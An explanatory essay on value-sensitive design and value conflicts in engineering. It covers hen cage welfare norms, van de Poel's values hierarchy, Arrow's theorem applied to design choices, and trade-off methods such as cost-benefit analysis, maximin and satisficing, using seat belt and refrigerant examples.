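| A perch to rest on | None | 15 cm of perch per hen |

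A sheet of A4 paper measures about 620 square centimetres, so the old minimum gave a hen less than three-quarters of a sheet and the new one gives it about a sheet and a fifth. Legislators derived 450, 550 and 750 square centimetres from the same value and the same norm. They can learn from the science of hen behaviour what a hen is able to do in each space, but not how much space is enough. The cost to producers presumably influenced their choices, though cost has no place in a hierarchy with animal welfare at the top.

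The enriched cage seems to fail the adequacy test. Humane Society International's *Welfare Issues with Furnished Cages* (2024) cites a study requested by the European Parliament that listed the inability to forage and to dust-bathe among the main factors to consider in moving to cage-free systems. Humane Society International campaigns on animal welfare, so it is not neutral. But if the finding is right, a producer can supply the prescribed litter and still leave the hens without a proper dust bath. The norm was sound, but the legislators lost part of it when they wrote the requirement. About 152 million hens, or 39.2 per cent of the EU's 387 million laying hens, lived in furnished cages in 2023.

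One can also question the conception of welfare behind the norms. The Delft institute's account of the lecture leaves it to people who know about animals to say whether another conception would have led to other norms. *Highlighting ethical decisions underlying the scoring of animal welfare* suggests that it might. Some theories tie welfare to life in an environment to which the species is adapted, while others tie it to the quality of the animal's mental states. Researchers often treat an animal's preferences as evidence of these states, assuming that pleasure and pain evolved to guide its choices. Norms taken from natural behaviour fit the first kind of theory easily. A designer who holds the second kind would want evidence that hens suffer without a dust bath, and might care more about disease and injury.

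An audience member at the lecture asked whether someone who cares about animal welfare should be designing a battery cage at all. Van de Poel acknowledged that what to design is an important moral question but said his approach does not cover it. The hierarchy begins after someone has chosen the product. This is a serious limitation in the hen case, since the most effective step for the hens may have been to abandon the cage.

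### What a tidy diagram can hide

At every level, somebody makes a judgement that others could reasonably dispute. The finished diagram shows those judgements as lines between boxes, which a reader can easily mistake for logical deductions. A figure such as 750 square centimetres looks like a measurement but is partly a decision. The author from the Delft institute objects more narrowly that three levels leave out conceptualisation altogether, and proposes a fourth level for it.

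The textbook's hierarchy for Google Glass, the company's computerised spectacles, has well-being at the top and connectivity just below, as a means to it. Drawing that one line between them means assuming that connectivity makes people better off, though many people think they would be better off if they were less connected.

Van de Poel agrees that the steps are value judgements and that designers can often defend more than one specification. He replies that every design process involves such judgements, and that drawing the hierarchy opens them to criticism. Two people who argue about a cage can find out whether they disagree about what welfare is, whether hens need perches, or how many centimetres to require. He also argues that when a design affects people other than its designers, a democratic society that respects their moral autonomy should let them see the choices made on their behalf.

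The hen case mostly supports van de Poel. Setting the norms and requirements side by side makes it easy to see that the problem with dust baths lies in the rule about litter, which can be fixed without reopening the whole question of animal welfare. But the diagram records only the options the designers chose, not the larger cage they considered or why they rejected it. Critics need that information most, so his reply works best if designers also record the alternatives at each step and the reasons for their choices.

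### A criticism from software engineering

Some software engineers think that value-oriented methods still stop too early. In *Design Requirements for Value-Critical Systems* (2026), Herrmann, Schmid and colleagues examine value-critical systems, such as health trackers, credit scoring and social media, in which alignment with stakeholders' values is central to design, operation and acceptance.

They accept that value-sensitive design is good at finding out what people value. They mainly object that it lacks concrete mechanisms for turning those values into properties of a system, so the values remain largely qualitative. They also argue that its methods for handling tensions add up stakeholders' responses without accounting for differences in power, and that it offers little help once the system is in use.

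The standard checklists of software engineering do no better, in their view. The international standard ISO/IEC 25010 lists qualities such as safety and security, which are means of supporting values such as health and privacy. A product can have a listed quality and still fail to support the value, which makes the quality an inadequate specification in van de Poel's terms. For instance, designers may simplify an interface to make it accessible and, in doing so, remove information that some users with specific needs depend on.

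Herrmann and colleagues propose five requirements for the design of such systems:

1. Capture the diversity of values across cultures, organisations and individuals, by grouping stakeholders with similar values at a manageable level of detail.
2. Represent each value explicitly, let stakeholders define what it means in context, and make it traceable to design decisions, components and observable outcomes.
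3. Make values comparable, so that stakeholders can negotiate trade-offs, and document what they decide.
4. Evaluate the system by how it behaves, with metrics and tests of robustness as well as surveys and interviews.
5. Keep revising the values and their interpretation after the system is in use.

The second proposal is close to the values hierarchy, which has linked values to requirements since 2013. Herrmann and colleagues do not cite van de Poel, and their main complaint applies better to Friedman's original method than to the Delft version. But while the hierarchy ends with the requirement, they would also trace the value through to how the running system behaves, where the failure of the light bulbs or of the overworked office would show up. They have only proposed this, and leave applying it to a real system for future work.

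Herrmann and colleagues call for metrics, but Kroes and van de Poel had already argued in 2015 that nobody can measure values objectively, because choosing what to measure requires a further value judgement. Herrmann and colleagues partly accommodate this objection by asking evaluators to state which interpretation of a value a metric captures, since people understand fairness, for example, in ways that may be incompatible. An office can then use a metric to check whether it has met its own definition of fairness, but the people it judges can still object to that definition.

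## What a value conflict is, and why no general formula settles it

*Ethical Issues in the Design of Ultra-Lightweight Vehicles* (Cummings and van Gorp, 2004) describes a team of students at Delft designing a sustainable family car that would weigh no more than 400 kilograms. A lighter car uses less fuel, but van de Poel points out that the lower the weight limit, the harder it is to fit airbags or anti-lock brakes. The students could write requirements for sustainability and safety that nobody would fault and still have no design that was best on both.

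### When values conflict

Van de Poel's definition of a value conflict has three conditions:

1. Someone has to choose between at least two options, and at least two values are relevant to the choice.
2. At least two of these values pick different options as best.
3. No value trumps all the others. One value trumps another if any amount of it, however small, is worth more than any amount of the other, however large.

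Suppose the students must choose between a 400-kilogram car without airbags and a 700-kilogram car with them, and both safety and sustainability matter to the choice. The heavier car is safer, and the lighter one is more sustainable. If one car were both lighter and safer, the students could simply choose it. For this to be a value conflict, it must also be true that neither value trumps the other. If safety trumped sustainability, the students would have to accept any increase in fuel consumption for the slightest reduction in risk. If sustainability trumped safety, they would have to leave out the seat belts to save a few kilograms. Few people would accept either, so this is a value conflict.

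However, this may depend on how the students have specified safety. According to *Value conflicts*, a page from a TU Delft online course, heavier cars are safer but more polluting. They are safer for the people inside them, but they hit pedestrians and smaller cars harder. A team that also considers the people outside the car may find that safety no longer clearly favours the heavy design.

A person working alone can face this kind of conflict. A disagreement among several people is a different problem, for example when they disagree about whether sustainability should matter in a car at all.

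### Why a conflict need not be a dilemma

The British philosopher Bernard Williams described a moral dilemma as a situation in which an agent ought to do one thing, ought to do another, and cannot do both. The students cannot choose both cars either, but so far we know only that the heavy car is best for safety and the light one is best for sustainability. To get a dilemma, we would have to add that the students *ought* to choose the heavy car because it is best for safety, and *ought* to choose the light one because it is best for sustainability.

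Van de Poel gives two reasons for not adding this step. First, "ought" expresses a judgment based on everything relevant to the choice, so it cannot follow from a single value unless that value overrides the rest, and in a value conflict none does. Second, the step assumes that people are obliged to choose whatever yields the most of a value, which many philosophers reject. More safety may be better than less, but a company doesn't necessarily do wrong by selling a car that is merely safe enough.

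The argument about maximising is the stronger of the two. If every "ought" already takes everything into account, no two can conflict, so some philosophers deny that moral dilemmas exist. Van de Poel, however, thinks a value conflict becomes a dilemma when each value comes with an obligation to reach a certain minimum and no available option meets every minimum. Suppose the light car would kill its occupants in any ordinary collision, the heavy one would exceed every defensible limit on emissions, and the students had no third design. They would then face a dilemma, at least if they had to build one of the two.

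### Conflicts in the values and conflicts in the means

In *Algorithms and values in justice and security*, Hayes, van de Poel and Steen (2020) distinguish contingent value conflicts, which depend on the available technical solutions, from inherent conflicts, which lie in the values themselves. A designer may be able to remove a contingent conflict by inventing something, but not an inherent one.

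Hayes and colleagues examined seven values that matter for algorithms used by police and courts: accuracy, autonomy, privacy, fairness, ownership, accountability and transparency. Making such an algorithm fairer can make it less accurate, but they regard this conflict as contingent because it depends on the technique the designers choose. They could think of no inherent conflict among the seven values, and they count this in favour of their framework. The only relations they found between the values themselves were supportive. Privacy supports autonomy, for instance, because people under constant surveillance find it hard to think and decide for themselves.

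Ownership and transparency may be an exception. Hayes and colleagues describe ownership as a bundle of rights that includes control over how others use and distribute the algorithm, and transparency as the availability of information about it. An owner who uses this control to keep the algorithm secret makes it less transparent, whatever the technology. Hayes and colleagues discuss opening the algorithm only to auditors, which may be sensible but only partly satisfies each value.

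Another possible example of an inherent conflict is the salary of a public official. If privacy means secrecy, and transparency means that anyone can look up the salary, no database can provide both. But if privacy means that information flows according to the norms of its context, the conflict may disappear, since people may well expect public salaries to be public. So whether a conflict is inherent can depend on how one conceptualises the values.

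Designers who stop at conceptual analysis can also mistake a contingent conflict for an inherent one and give up too early. Mok and Hyysalo studied plans for solar energy at a heritage site of Aalto University in Finland. Their conceptual analysis suggested that preserving the site might conflict irresolvably with modernising its energy supply. They then tested several prototypes and found a potentially acceptable compromise, an installation with what they called "subtle visibility".

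### Do values never conflict?

*Values Never Conflict, Only Practices Do*, the Delft Design for Values Institute's account of one of its meetings, presents the bolder claim that values as such never conflict and that only the practices in which people embed them do. If so, people can resolve a conflict by redesigning the practice, and often the technology that shapes it, without deciding which value comes first. Van den Hoven, for example, argues that we should look for an information system that respects both privacy and security before giving up either for the other.

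The light car supports this view, because part of the conflict between lightness and safety comes from what other people drive. Suppose a 400-kilogram car meets a 1,600-kilogram car head-on, both travelling at 50 kilometres per hour, and the two lock together. By conservation of momentum, the wreck moves at 30 kilometres per hour in the heavy car's direction. The heavy car's velocity has changed by 20 kilometres per hour, and the light car's by 80, from 50 in one direction to 30 in the other. If both cars had weighed 400 kilograms, each would have changed velocity by 50 kilometres per hour.

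The claim is hard to defend as a general truth, though. It is trivially true if it means only that abstract values don't determine a choice until someone has options to choose from. Van de Poel makes a similar point when he says that conflicts in design are in practice always between specifications of values. But if the claim means that every conflict would disappear under some change of practice, the official's salary is a counterexample, at least when privacy means secrecy. Hayes and colleagues found no inherent conflicts among seven values, but this doesn't show that there are none anywhere.

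The claim is more useful as advice. The full title of the Delft Design for Values Institute's piece says only that design solutions "may" exist, and designers who believe this will at least look for them. Friedman recommends a similar attitude. Hospital records, for example, have to be secure, but doctors also have to be able to open them quickly. A team that sees this as a tension rather than a trade-off will not only ask which of the two matters more, but also consider designs that balance them without being the best possible on either, giving it more options.

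But students who have to hand in a design by June cannot change what everyone else drives. They have to choose from the designs they have, and a formula that combined the ranking of the designs under each value into an overall ranking would help.

### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that no such formula can meet a few conditions that look harmless. He was still a graduate student at the time, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014). He studied procedures that combine several people's rankings of some alternatives, from better to worse, into one ranking for the group. These procedures use only the order in which each person ranks the alternatives, not how strongly anyone prefers one to another.

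In 2005 the Delft philosopher Maarten Franssen argued that Arrow's theorem applies fully to engineering design. In his version, criteria such as values replace the voters, and designs replace the candidates. A voter's preference for one candidate over another becomes one design doing better than another on a given value. The table gives Arrow's five conditions for both voting and design.

| Condition | For voters and candidates | For values and designs |
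|---|---|---|
| Collective rationality | The group ranks all candidates, and if it puts A above B and B above C, it puts A above C | The overall ranking covers all designs and never goes in a circle |
| Unrestricted domain | The procedure works however the voters rank the candidates | The formula works however the values rank the designs |
| Pareto principle | If every voter prefers A to B, so does the group | If A does better than B on every value, it ranks higher overall |
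| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The group's order of A and B depends only on how each voter orders those two | A third design makes no difference to the order of A and B |
| No dictator | No single voter's preferences always prevail | No single value always decides the order |

Arrow proved that no procedure meets all five conditions when there are at least three candidates and a finite number of voters, with at least two. If Franssen is right, the same holds for using two or more values to choose among three or more designs. Arrow's ban on dictators is close to van de Poel's condition that no value trumps all the others, so a designer who faces a value conflict has already accepted something like that ban.

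Suppose the students now have three designs. Car A is a large steel car with every safety feature, car B is a light carbon-fibre car with airbags, and car C is a small steel car without airbags. The students care about safety, sustainability and affordability, and the cars rank as follows on each value.

| Value | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | A | B | C |
| Sustainability | B | C | A |
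| Affordability | C | A | B |

The students decide to compare the cars two at a time, preferring the one that does better on most of the values. A beats B on safety and affordability, and B beats C on safety and sustainability. So A should beat C, but C beats A on sustainability and affordability. The ranking is circular, and whichever car the students choose, another does better on two of the three values. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox for voters in 1785.

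The students might switch to points, with three for a first place, two for a second and one for a third. Each car then gets six points, so all three tie. But if they drop car C and award two points for a first place and one for a second, A gets five and B gets four. A now ranks above B instead of tying with it, only because C was removed, which violates the independence condition.

This example illustrates the theorem but does not prove it, since it covers only two of the procedures the theorem covers. One well-known proof starts with the group of all voters, who can settle the order of any two candidates because of the Pareto principle. It then shows that whenever a group of two or more can settle the order of any two candidates, some smaller group within it can too. Repeating this step leaves a single voter, who is a dictator.

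### Does the theorem apply to values?

Voters usually count equally, whereas safety may matter more than affordability. None of Arrow's conditions requires equal treatment, so his theorem also covers formulas that give some values more influence than others, as long as no value decides everything. Gaertner (2018), in *Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem*, suggests accounting for the difference by counting an important criterion more than once or, better, adding a closely related one, but this is hardly necessary.

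Asking only for the best design, without ranking the rest, doesn't help, because Mas-Colell and Sonnenschein proved a similar theorem for that case in 1972.

The philosopher Susan Hurley raised a more serious objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses. Voters can change their minds, but a moral value can rank a given set of options in only one way. The car without airbags could not suddenly rank higher on safety, so Hurley questioned why a formula should have to handle every conceivable combination of rankings. Van de Poel answers that the condition reflects the wish for a formula that works in general. Hurley's objection therefore still allows that the students could reach a reasoned decision about these three cars. A company that wants one formula for all its future products is in a different position, because it does not yet know how they will rank on each value.

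Scott and Antonsson, two engineering researchers, argued in 1999 that engineering criteria are too orderly for the theorem to matter. Under almost all of them, less is better, more is better, or closer to some target is better. Such criteria are often *single-peaked*, which means that one can line up the options so that each criterion ranks one option highest and ranks the others lower the further they lie from it on either side. With an odd number of single-peaked criteria, majority comparison never produces a cycle.

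But a set of criteria can fail to be single-peaked even when, on each criterion, more is always better or less is always better. Gaertner gives an example with four options compared on weight, power-to-weight ratio and cost. Three of the options come out in rotated order, just like the students' cars. Scott and Antonsson may be right about many engineering problems, but designers have to check each one.

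Van de Poel mentions an exception to the Pareto principle. Some people may want a car to look robust only if it is safe, so that its looks don't mislead anyone. Of two unsafe cars, the one that is slightly safer and looks much more robust could then be worse overall, even though it scores higher on both criteria. Even the Pareto principle is too strong for values that interact in this way.

### Three ways around the theorem

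Arrow's result applies to procedures that use only rankings. A formula that uses more information may avoid it, but measuring how much better one design is than another on each value is not enough. Such measurements form an *interval scale*, like degrees Celsius, where differences are meaningful but the zero point is arbitrary. Impossibility results like Arrow's still hold if each value has its own interval scale and the scales can't be compared. Van de Poel lists three kinds of information that would be enough to avoid them.

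One is a *ratio scale* for each value. Such a scale, like those for length and weight, has a true zero, so we can say that one design has twice as much of the value as another. The designer can then multiply the scores. Suppose design D scores 8 on safety and 3 on sustainability, and design E scores 5 on both. The products are 24 and 25, so E ranks higher. If sustainability is measured in units a tenth the size, the products become 240 and 250, and E still ranks higher. Changing a unit multiplies every design's product by the same positive number, which cannot change their order.

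Adding the scores does not have this advantage. D wins by 11 to 10 in the original units, but E wins by 55 to 38 in the smaller ones. So designers need a common unit for the values to add scores, but not to multiply them.

Multiplication works only for positive scores, though. A design that scored −2 on safety and −3 on sustainability would get a product of 6 and rank above one that scored 1 and 5. A cleverer formula would not solve this. Weymark and Tsui (1997), in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, proved that if scores are never negative, a continuous ranking that respects the Pareto principle has to come from a product of this kind, in which some scores may carry more weight than others. If scores can also be negative, such a ranking has to make one criterion a dictator. Nebel (2023), in *Strong dictatorship via ratio-scale measurable utilities*, gives a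 simpler proof. This limitation matters for design because designs can do harm as well as good.

Franssen doubts that ratio scales for values exist. Nebel (2024) explains in *Extensive measurement in social choice* that the standard way to construct such a scale is to compare objects that can be joined so that their amounts add up. For example, two one-metre rods laid end to end make two metres. Franssen asks what joining two designs could mean. If it meant taking the better feature of each, joining a design with its own copy would give back the same design, when it ought to give twice the value. The ratio scales engineers use for fuel consumption and weight measure physical quantities, so a car that uses half as much fuel as another is not necessarily twice as good for sustainability.

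Van de Poel adds that it is unclear what the product of safety and sustainability would represent. In physics, mass times velocity is momentum, but no similar product is known for values. Engineers do have a "weighted-product method" for choosing between designs, but the scores must still satisfy its assumptions about what they mean.

A designer can also avoid Arrow's result by comparing the values with each other, which requires some form of *commensurability*. There are two forms. With *unit commensurability*, the designer can express a gain in one value in units of another. If a point of safety is worth as much as a point of sustainability, choosing D over E gains three points and loses two, so D is better. This assumes that a large enough gain in one value can make up for any loss in another.

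With *level commensurability*, a designer can say whether a design's level of safety is higher or lower than its own or another design's level of sustainability. D's weakest score is 3 and E's is 5, so a designer who wants to avoid a poor result on any value will choose E. The designer does not need to know how much safety a unit of sustainability is worth, but does need to judge, for example, whether one car's safety is worse than another car's sustainability, and it is hard to know how to begin making that judgment.

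Neither form implies the other. We can know that one hiker has climbed 200 metres and another 100 without knowing who is now higher, and we can know who is higher without knowing by how much.

Designers may be able to compare values only within limits. A part that is too weak will break, for example, and no saving in cost makes up for that. The ways around the theorem also give different results. Given the same four scores, a designer who compares gains and losses would choose D, while one who looks at the weakest value would choose E. So commensurability makes consistent formulas possible, but the designer still has to choose among them.

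### Values that resist a price

The philosopher Joseph Raz argued in 1986 that some values would remain hard to compare even if we could measure them better. He held that refusing to exchange a friend for money is part of what it is to be a friend. Someone who names a sum for which they would betray a friend, even a very large one, is therefore failing to be a friend rather than misjudging how much friendship is worth. Philosophers call this *constitutive incommensurability*, because the refusal helps to constitute the value.

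If Raz is right, a formula that puts a price on friendship misrepresents it, however carefully the price is calculated. Surveys that ask people how much they would pay do not solve the problem either.

Friendship excludes treating a friend as something to sell, but the argument does not show that friendship can never involve sacrifice or loss. A person can move to another city for a better-paid job and see less of a friend without betraying anyone.

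Van de Poel thinks that constitutive incommensurability is especially likely for moral values and for values that shape people's relationships and identities. Confidentiality between doctors and patients is a good candidate, since a doctor who would sell a patient's records at the right price has not understood confidentiality. Car safety is a less convincing candidate. Engineers routinely accept slightly less safety to save weight or money, and nobody concludes that they misunderstand what safety is. They could be accused of misunderstanding it if they sold a car they knew to be deadly because the profit exceeded the expected damages. Raz's argument therefore seems to rule out some exchanges, but not every comparison between safety and other things.

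### Options on a par

Even when two values have no common unit, a designer may still be able to compare options that involve them. People can often tell that one policy is more just than another, although there is no unit of justice. In 2022 the philosopher Atay Kozlovski argued that methods for handling value conflicts in design, including van de Poel's, do not deal adequately with incommensurable values. His remedy is the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea that two options can be *on a par*, which she adds to the usual three relations of better, worse and equally good.

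Kozlovski's example is a choice between two nuclear reactors. The HTR-PM, a gas-cooled reactor, scores 8 on security and 4 on sustainability. The MSR, a molten salt reactor, scores 3 on security and 9 on sustainability. He assumes points on one scale can't be converted into points on the other. If a security score of 3 is unacceptable, the HTR-PM is the better choice. But if both reactors are acceptable, it may be that neither is better overall.

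A standard argument against calling the reactors equally good is that, if they were, raising the MSR's sustainability from 9 to 9.1 would make it the better choice. But someone who could not decide before would probably still be unable to decide. Kozlovski relies mainly on a simpler argument: equally good options are interchangeable, and a very secure reactor is not interchangeable with a very sustainable one.

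The distinction matters in practice because it is reasonable to toss a coin between equally good options, but tossing a coin to choose a country's reactor seems wrong. Chang holds that when options are on a par, the reasons that the facts supply have run out, and the people choosing can create a new reason by committing themselves. She compares this to promising to meet a friend for lunch at one o'clock, which gives you a reason to be at the restaurant that you may not have had before. Similarly, a society could commit itself to being green and so make the MSR the rational choice for it. Such a commitment counts only after the other reasons have run out, so it cannot justify a reactor that is unacceptable or plainly worse.

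In Arrow's terms, Kozlovski gives up collective rationality, because a ranking with options on a par is incomplete. A designer therefore does not need to invent weights to make a formula produce a winner. The designer can report that several designs are acceptable and none is best, and then say openly what the choice between them commits everyone to.

Parity also gives stakeholders' preferences a more definite role. Kozlovski worries that designers who survey stakeholders may treat what people want as proof of what is right. If the options are on a par, none of them is wrong, and designers can ask people which they prefer to find out what they are prepared to commit to. The same reasoning applies to the values hierarchy. Van de Poel accepts that a value can have several adequate specifications but says little about how to choose among them. If they are on a par, a team can commit to one without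 having to show that it is the best.

Kozlovski assumes that Chang can defend parity, but philosophers still dispute whether it exists. Even if it does, designers may find it hard to recognise. A team that cannot say which design is better may have found two options on a par, or it may not know enough about them yet. Chang distinguishes these cases in principle, but they can feel the same to the team, and a team tired of arguing will be tempted to declare parity too soon.

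It is also unclear who should make the commitment. Kozlovski discusses a news feed that could show people either opinions unlike their own or opinions they already tend to agree with. The company could commit to one design, each user could choose, or the government could decide for everyone. He suggests as a rule of thumb that the people whom the design affects should make the commitment, but he grants that this needs more work. The rule is hard to apply to the reactors, for instance. A country may commit itself to being green and build the MSR, but the people who live next to it bear most of the risk from its lower security, and it is not obvious that the rest of the country's commitment gives them any reason to accept it.

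## Five ways of choosing between conflicting values

Van de Poel compares five methods for choosing between designs when values conflict, and adds innovation as a sixth option where a new design might ease the conflict. Cost-benefit analysis, direct trade-offs and maximin avoid Arrow's theorem by comparing values with one another. Satisficing and respecification do not require this comparison, but they give up Arrow's condition of collective rationality because they do not produce a complete ranking of designs from best to worst.

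### A seat belt and a refrigerator

Suppose a car designer can choose between three seat belts. Drivers can leave an ordinary belt unfastened, and some do. An automatic belt prevents the car from starting until the driver fastens it. A belt with a warning signal makes an irritating noise until the driver fastens it. If safety means a low risk of death or injury, and freedom means an uninfluenced choice about wearing the belt, the automatic belt is best for safety and the ordinary belt is best for freedom. The belt with the warning signal comes second on both.

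The other example is a real case, the search for a new refrigerator coolant. From the 1930s, most household refrigerators used CFC 12, which is non-toxic, does not burn and cools well, but damages the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 called for large cuts in the use of such substances, and many countries banned them in the 1990s. In *Investigating Ethical Issues in Engineering Design*, van de Poel (2001) reconstructed the search from engineering journals, conference papers and interviews. The engineers specified safety as non-flammability and health as non-toxicity. For the environment, they wanted a low ozone depletion potential and a low *global warming potential*, the warming a kilogram of a substance causes over a set period, here 100 years, compared with a kilogram of carbon dioxide.

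In December 1987 the engineers McLinden and Didion, of the US National Bureau of Standards, published a triangular diagram of candidate refrigerants. A hydrocarbon such as methane, which contains only carbon and hydrogen, is at the top. Each step down replaces one hydrogen atom with chlorine (to the left) or fluorine (to the right). Compounds near the top are flammable, and those near the chlorine corner are toxic. Those along the bottom edge, which have no hydrogen left, stay in the atmosphere for a long time. A companion paper, *Search for Alternative Refrigerants* (McLinden and Didion 1988), called such trade-offs inevitable and found that they vary systematically with molecular structure. Engineers could therefore estimate an untested compound's properties from its place in the triangle.

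Fewer chlorine atoms generally mean less damage to the ozone layer, and fewer fluorine atoms mean less warming. An engineer who wants to reduce both chlorine and fluorine has to use more hydrogen, which makes the compound flammable. The table gives van de Poel's figures from 2001 for warming and the flammability classes that engineers use. Class 1 substances do not spread a flame in the standard test, class 3 substances are highly flammable, and class 2 substances are in between.

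| Coolant | Hydrogen atoms | Damages ozone layer | Global warming potential | Flammability class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC 12 | 0 | Yes | 8,500 | 1 |
| HFC 134a | 2 | No | 1,300 | 1 |
| HFC 152a | 4 | No | 140 | 2 |
| Isobutane | 10 | No | 3 | 3 |

The classes come from ASHRAE, the American Society of Heating, Refrigerating and Air-Conditioning Engineers, which also sorts coolants by toxicity into classes A and B. Van de Poel once described class A as toxic and class B as non-toxic, but class A means lower toxicity and class B higher toxicity, according to ASHRAE's *Update on New Refrigerants Designations and Safety Classifications* (2025). This mistake does not affect his argument. His lecture slides in *New coolants* correctly list CFC 12, HFC 134a and isobutane as non-toxic. They also give higher warming figures, 10,900 for CFC 12 and 1,430 for HFC 134a, but the order of the coolants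 stays the same.

### Cost-benefit analysis

In a cost-benefit analysis, designers express every advantage and disadvantage of each design in money and compare the totals. This puts all the values on a common ratio scale, which provides more than enough information to avoid Arrow's theorem, but it is difficult to set a price for each advantage and disadvantage.

One way is to ask people how much they would pay for a certain level of safety, or to preserve a piece of nature. But people name a lower sum when asked what they would pay for something than when asked what they would accept to give it up. Horowitz and McConnell reviewed studies of this gap in 2002. Boyce and colleagues had earlier suggested that, for nature, the gap may reflect a moral value that people see in nature itself.

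The gap between what people would pay to keep something and what they would want for giving it up can decide the result. Suppose drivers would pay 50 euros on average to keep an ordinary seat belt but would want 200 euros to accept an automatic one, and the automatic belt's extra safety is worth 120 euros. The analysis favours the automatic belt if the analyst uses the 50 euro figure, and the ordinary belt if the analyst uses the 200 euro figure. To choose between the figures, the analyst has to decide whether drivers are entitled to drive without a belt, which is a large part of what the designers wanted to know.

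Income causes a similar problem. An extra 100 euros matters more to someone who has 100 euros than to someone who has 10,100. If rich drivers offer more for their freedom than poor drivers do, it may only be because they have more to spend.

The analyst also has to compare costs and benefits that arise at different times. A euro today can earn interest, so analysts discount future sums, and the result can depend heavily on the rate they choose. Climate damage of a million euros a century from now counts as about 370,000 euros today at a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, but only about 7,600 at 5 per cent. Someone who prefers HFC 134a could remove most of its distant climate damage from the calculation by choosing the higher rate.

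Designers who agree on every price still need a rule for comparing total costs and benefits. A design that costs 100 euros and brings benefits worth 150 has a larger net benefit than one that costs 10 and brings benefits worth 20, but the cheaper design returns more per euro. A designer who asks only whether benefits exceed costs would accept both.

The method can still be useful. When the economist Jan Tinbergen analysed the Dutch plan for flood defences in 1959, he treated safety as "imponderable" and put no price on it. The Dutch could then decide whether the extra safety was worth the net cost. This works when only one value is unpriced, but Tinbergen's analysis left out the environment. If safety and ecology are both imponderable and conflict, pricing everything else does not show how to choose between them.

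In *Ethical Questions in the Design of Technology*, Van de Poel and Royakkers (2011) consider cost-benefit analysis appropriate when designers want to optimise a product's economic value. They add that designers can include further ethical considerations in the choice, for example by accepting only options that make nobody worse off.

### Direct trade-offs

Designers can also leave out money and ask directly how much of one value makes up for a loss in another. To do this, they need an interval scale for each value and a common unit for gains and losses. This condition is called unit commensurability, and Arrow's theorem does not apply when it is met.

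For the refrigerants, global warming potential could measure sustainability, and the *lower flammability limit*, the smallest concentration in air at which a substance burns, could measure flammability. The designer would then have to say how large a drop in global warming potential makes up for a drop of one percentage point in this limit. But HFC 134a does not spread a flame in the standard test, so it has no such limit, and its difference from isobutane cannot be expressed in percentage points. The seat belt case is even harder, because statistics on deaths and injuries might provide an interval scale for safety, but nobody has a comparable scale for freedom.

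Engineers often get around this by giving scores. In *multiple criteria analysis*, they score each design on each criterion, weight each score by the criterion's importance and add up the results. Van de Poel and Royakkers show how this can mislead, using invented scores for two coolants on two equally important criteria, where higher scores are better.

| | HFC 134a | Isobutane |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, scored from 1 to 3 | 3 | 2 |
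| Environment, scored from 1 to 3 | 1 | 3 |
| **Total** | **4** | **5** |
| Safety, scored from 1 to 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Environment, scored from 1 to 5 | 2 | 4 |
| **Total** | **7** | **6** |

HFC 134a is safer and isobutane is better for the environment on both scales, but isobutane has the best total score on the shorter scale and HFC 134a has the best on the longer one. The engineers knew only how the coolants ranked on each criterion. Adding the scores treated these rankings as if they measured how much the coolants differed.

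Van de Poel and Royakkers conclude that both criteria need a ratio scale with the same unit. Van de Poel later required only interval scales with a common unit. Interval scales are enough because moving a scale's zero point adds the same amount to every design's total, which doesn't change which design scores highest.

The rate of exchange need not stay constant, since a car maker may reasonably pay more for a little extra safety in a dangerous car than in one that is already very safe. Designers also have to decide what to count. Engineers sometimes use the total warming a refrigerator causes, including the emissions from generating its electricity, instead of the global warming potential of its coolant. On this measure, a coolant that has a low global warming potential but makes the refrigerator use more power may do better than its rival over 20 years and worse over 500, because leaked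 coolant accounts for a larger share of the warming in the short run. As van de Poel points out, the choice of period involves a judgement about what we owe to future generations.

### Taboo trade-offs and moral minimums

Some trades seem wrong to people no matter what they would get in return. The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls them *taboo trade-offs*, and Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca call the values involved "protected". Raz's example of selling out a friend is one such trade. These trades differ from others because the gain does not cancel the loss. Someone who loses a good friend and gets a better job is still without the friend.

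Baron and Spranca suggest that protected values correspond to moral obligations. Van de Poel builds on this to propose a threshold. An obligation requires a certain minimum of a value, and designers may trade away only what exceeds that minimum. A manufacturer may not sell a refrigerator that is likely to explode, however little it warms the climate. But as long as the risk stays low enough to satisfy the obligation, the manufacturer may accept slightly more of it in return for much less warming.

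This explains why people accept a slightly less safe car but not one known to be deadly, since only the deadly car falls below the minimum. But people's refusal to trade a value is only evidence that they treat it as sacred. A driver might refuse to trade away the right to drive without a seat belt, but that would not oblige car makers to protect it. Van de Poel himself holds that a value needs reasons to support it, so designers have to argue for the obligation rather than infer it from a survey. He also concedes that it may be hard to say exactly where the minimum lies. This is awkward for a method that forbids all trades below the minimum and permits them above it, though it matters less if designers use the thresholds only to exclude options that clearly fall below them.

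### Maximin

When values have only level commensurability, designers can still avoid Arrow's theorem with the *maximin* rule. They find the value on which each design does worst, then choose the design whose worst result is least bad. To do this, they only have to rank results across different values, without measuring them in units.

The ordinary seat belt presumably does worst on safety and the automatic belt on freedom. So the designer has to decide whether the ordinary belt is worse for safety than the automatic belt is for freedom. If it is, the designer prefers the automatic belt and then compares it with the belt that has a warning signal. The designer will probably choose the belt with the warning signal, since it does not do badly on either value.

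It is still an odd question. Politicians who make seat belts compulsory in effect answer something like it, but they only have to do so once. A designer with seven values and a dozen designs would have to make many such comparisons.

Van de Poel describes maximin as strengthening the weakest link. It suits designers who above all want to avoid a poor result on any value, and it produces what he calls a kind of robust design. But it ignores everything except the weakest link. Suppose one seat belt scores 4 on safety and 5 on freedom, on a scale that allows such comparisons, and a modified version scores 3.9 on safety and 9 on freedom. A designer who follows maximin has to reject the modified version, and would have to do so however large the gain in freedom and however small the loss in safety.

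Maximin also fails to distinguish between options whose worst scores are equal. It ranks a belt that scores 4 and 9 the same as one that scores 4 and 5, although the first is clearly better. Designers can fix this by comparing the second-worst scores whenever the worst ones tie. This does not help with the tinkered belt, where the worst scores differ slightly.

### Satisficing and the choice of HFC 134a

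The economist Herbert Simon introduced the idea of *satisficing* in the 1950s. Someone who satisfices sets a threshold for what is good enough and accepts any option that reaches it. In design, each value has its own threshold. Designers check whether each design reaches every threshold, so they don't need to compare values such as safety and sustainability with each other. This sorts the designs into acceptable and unacceptable ones but doesn't rank them within either group.

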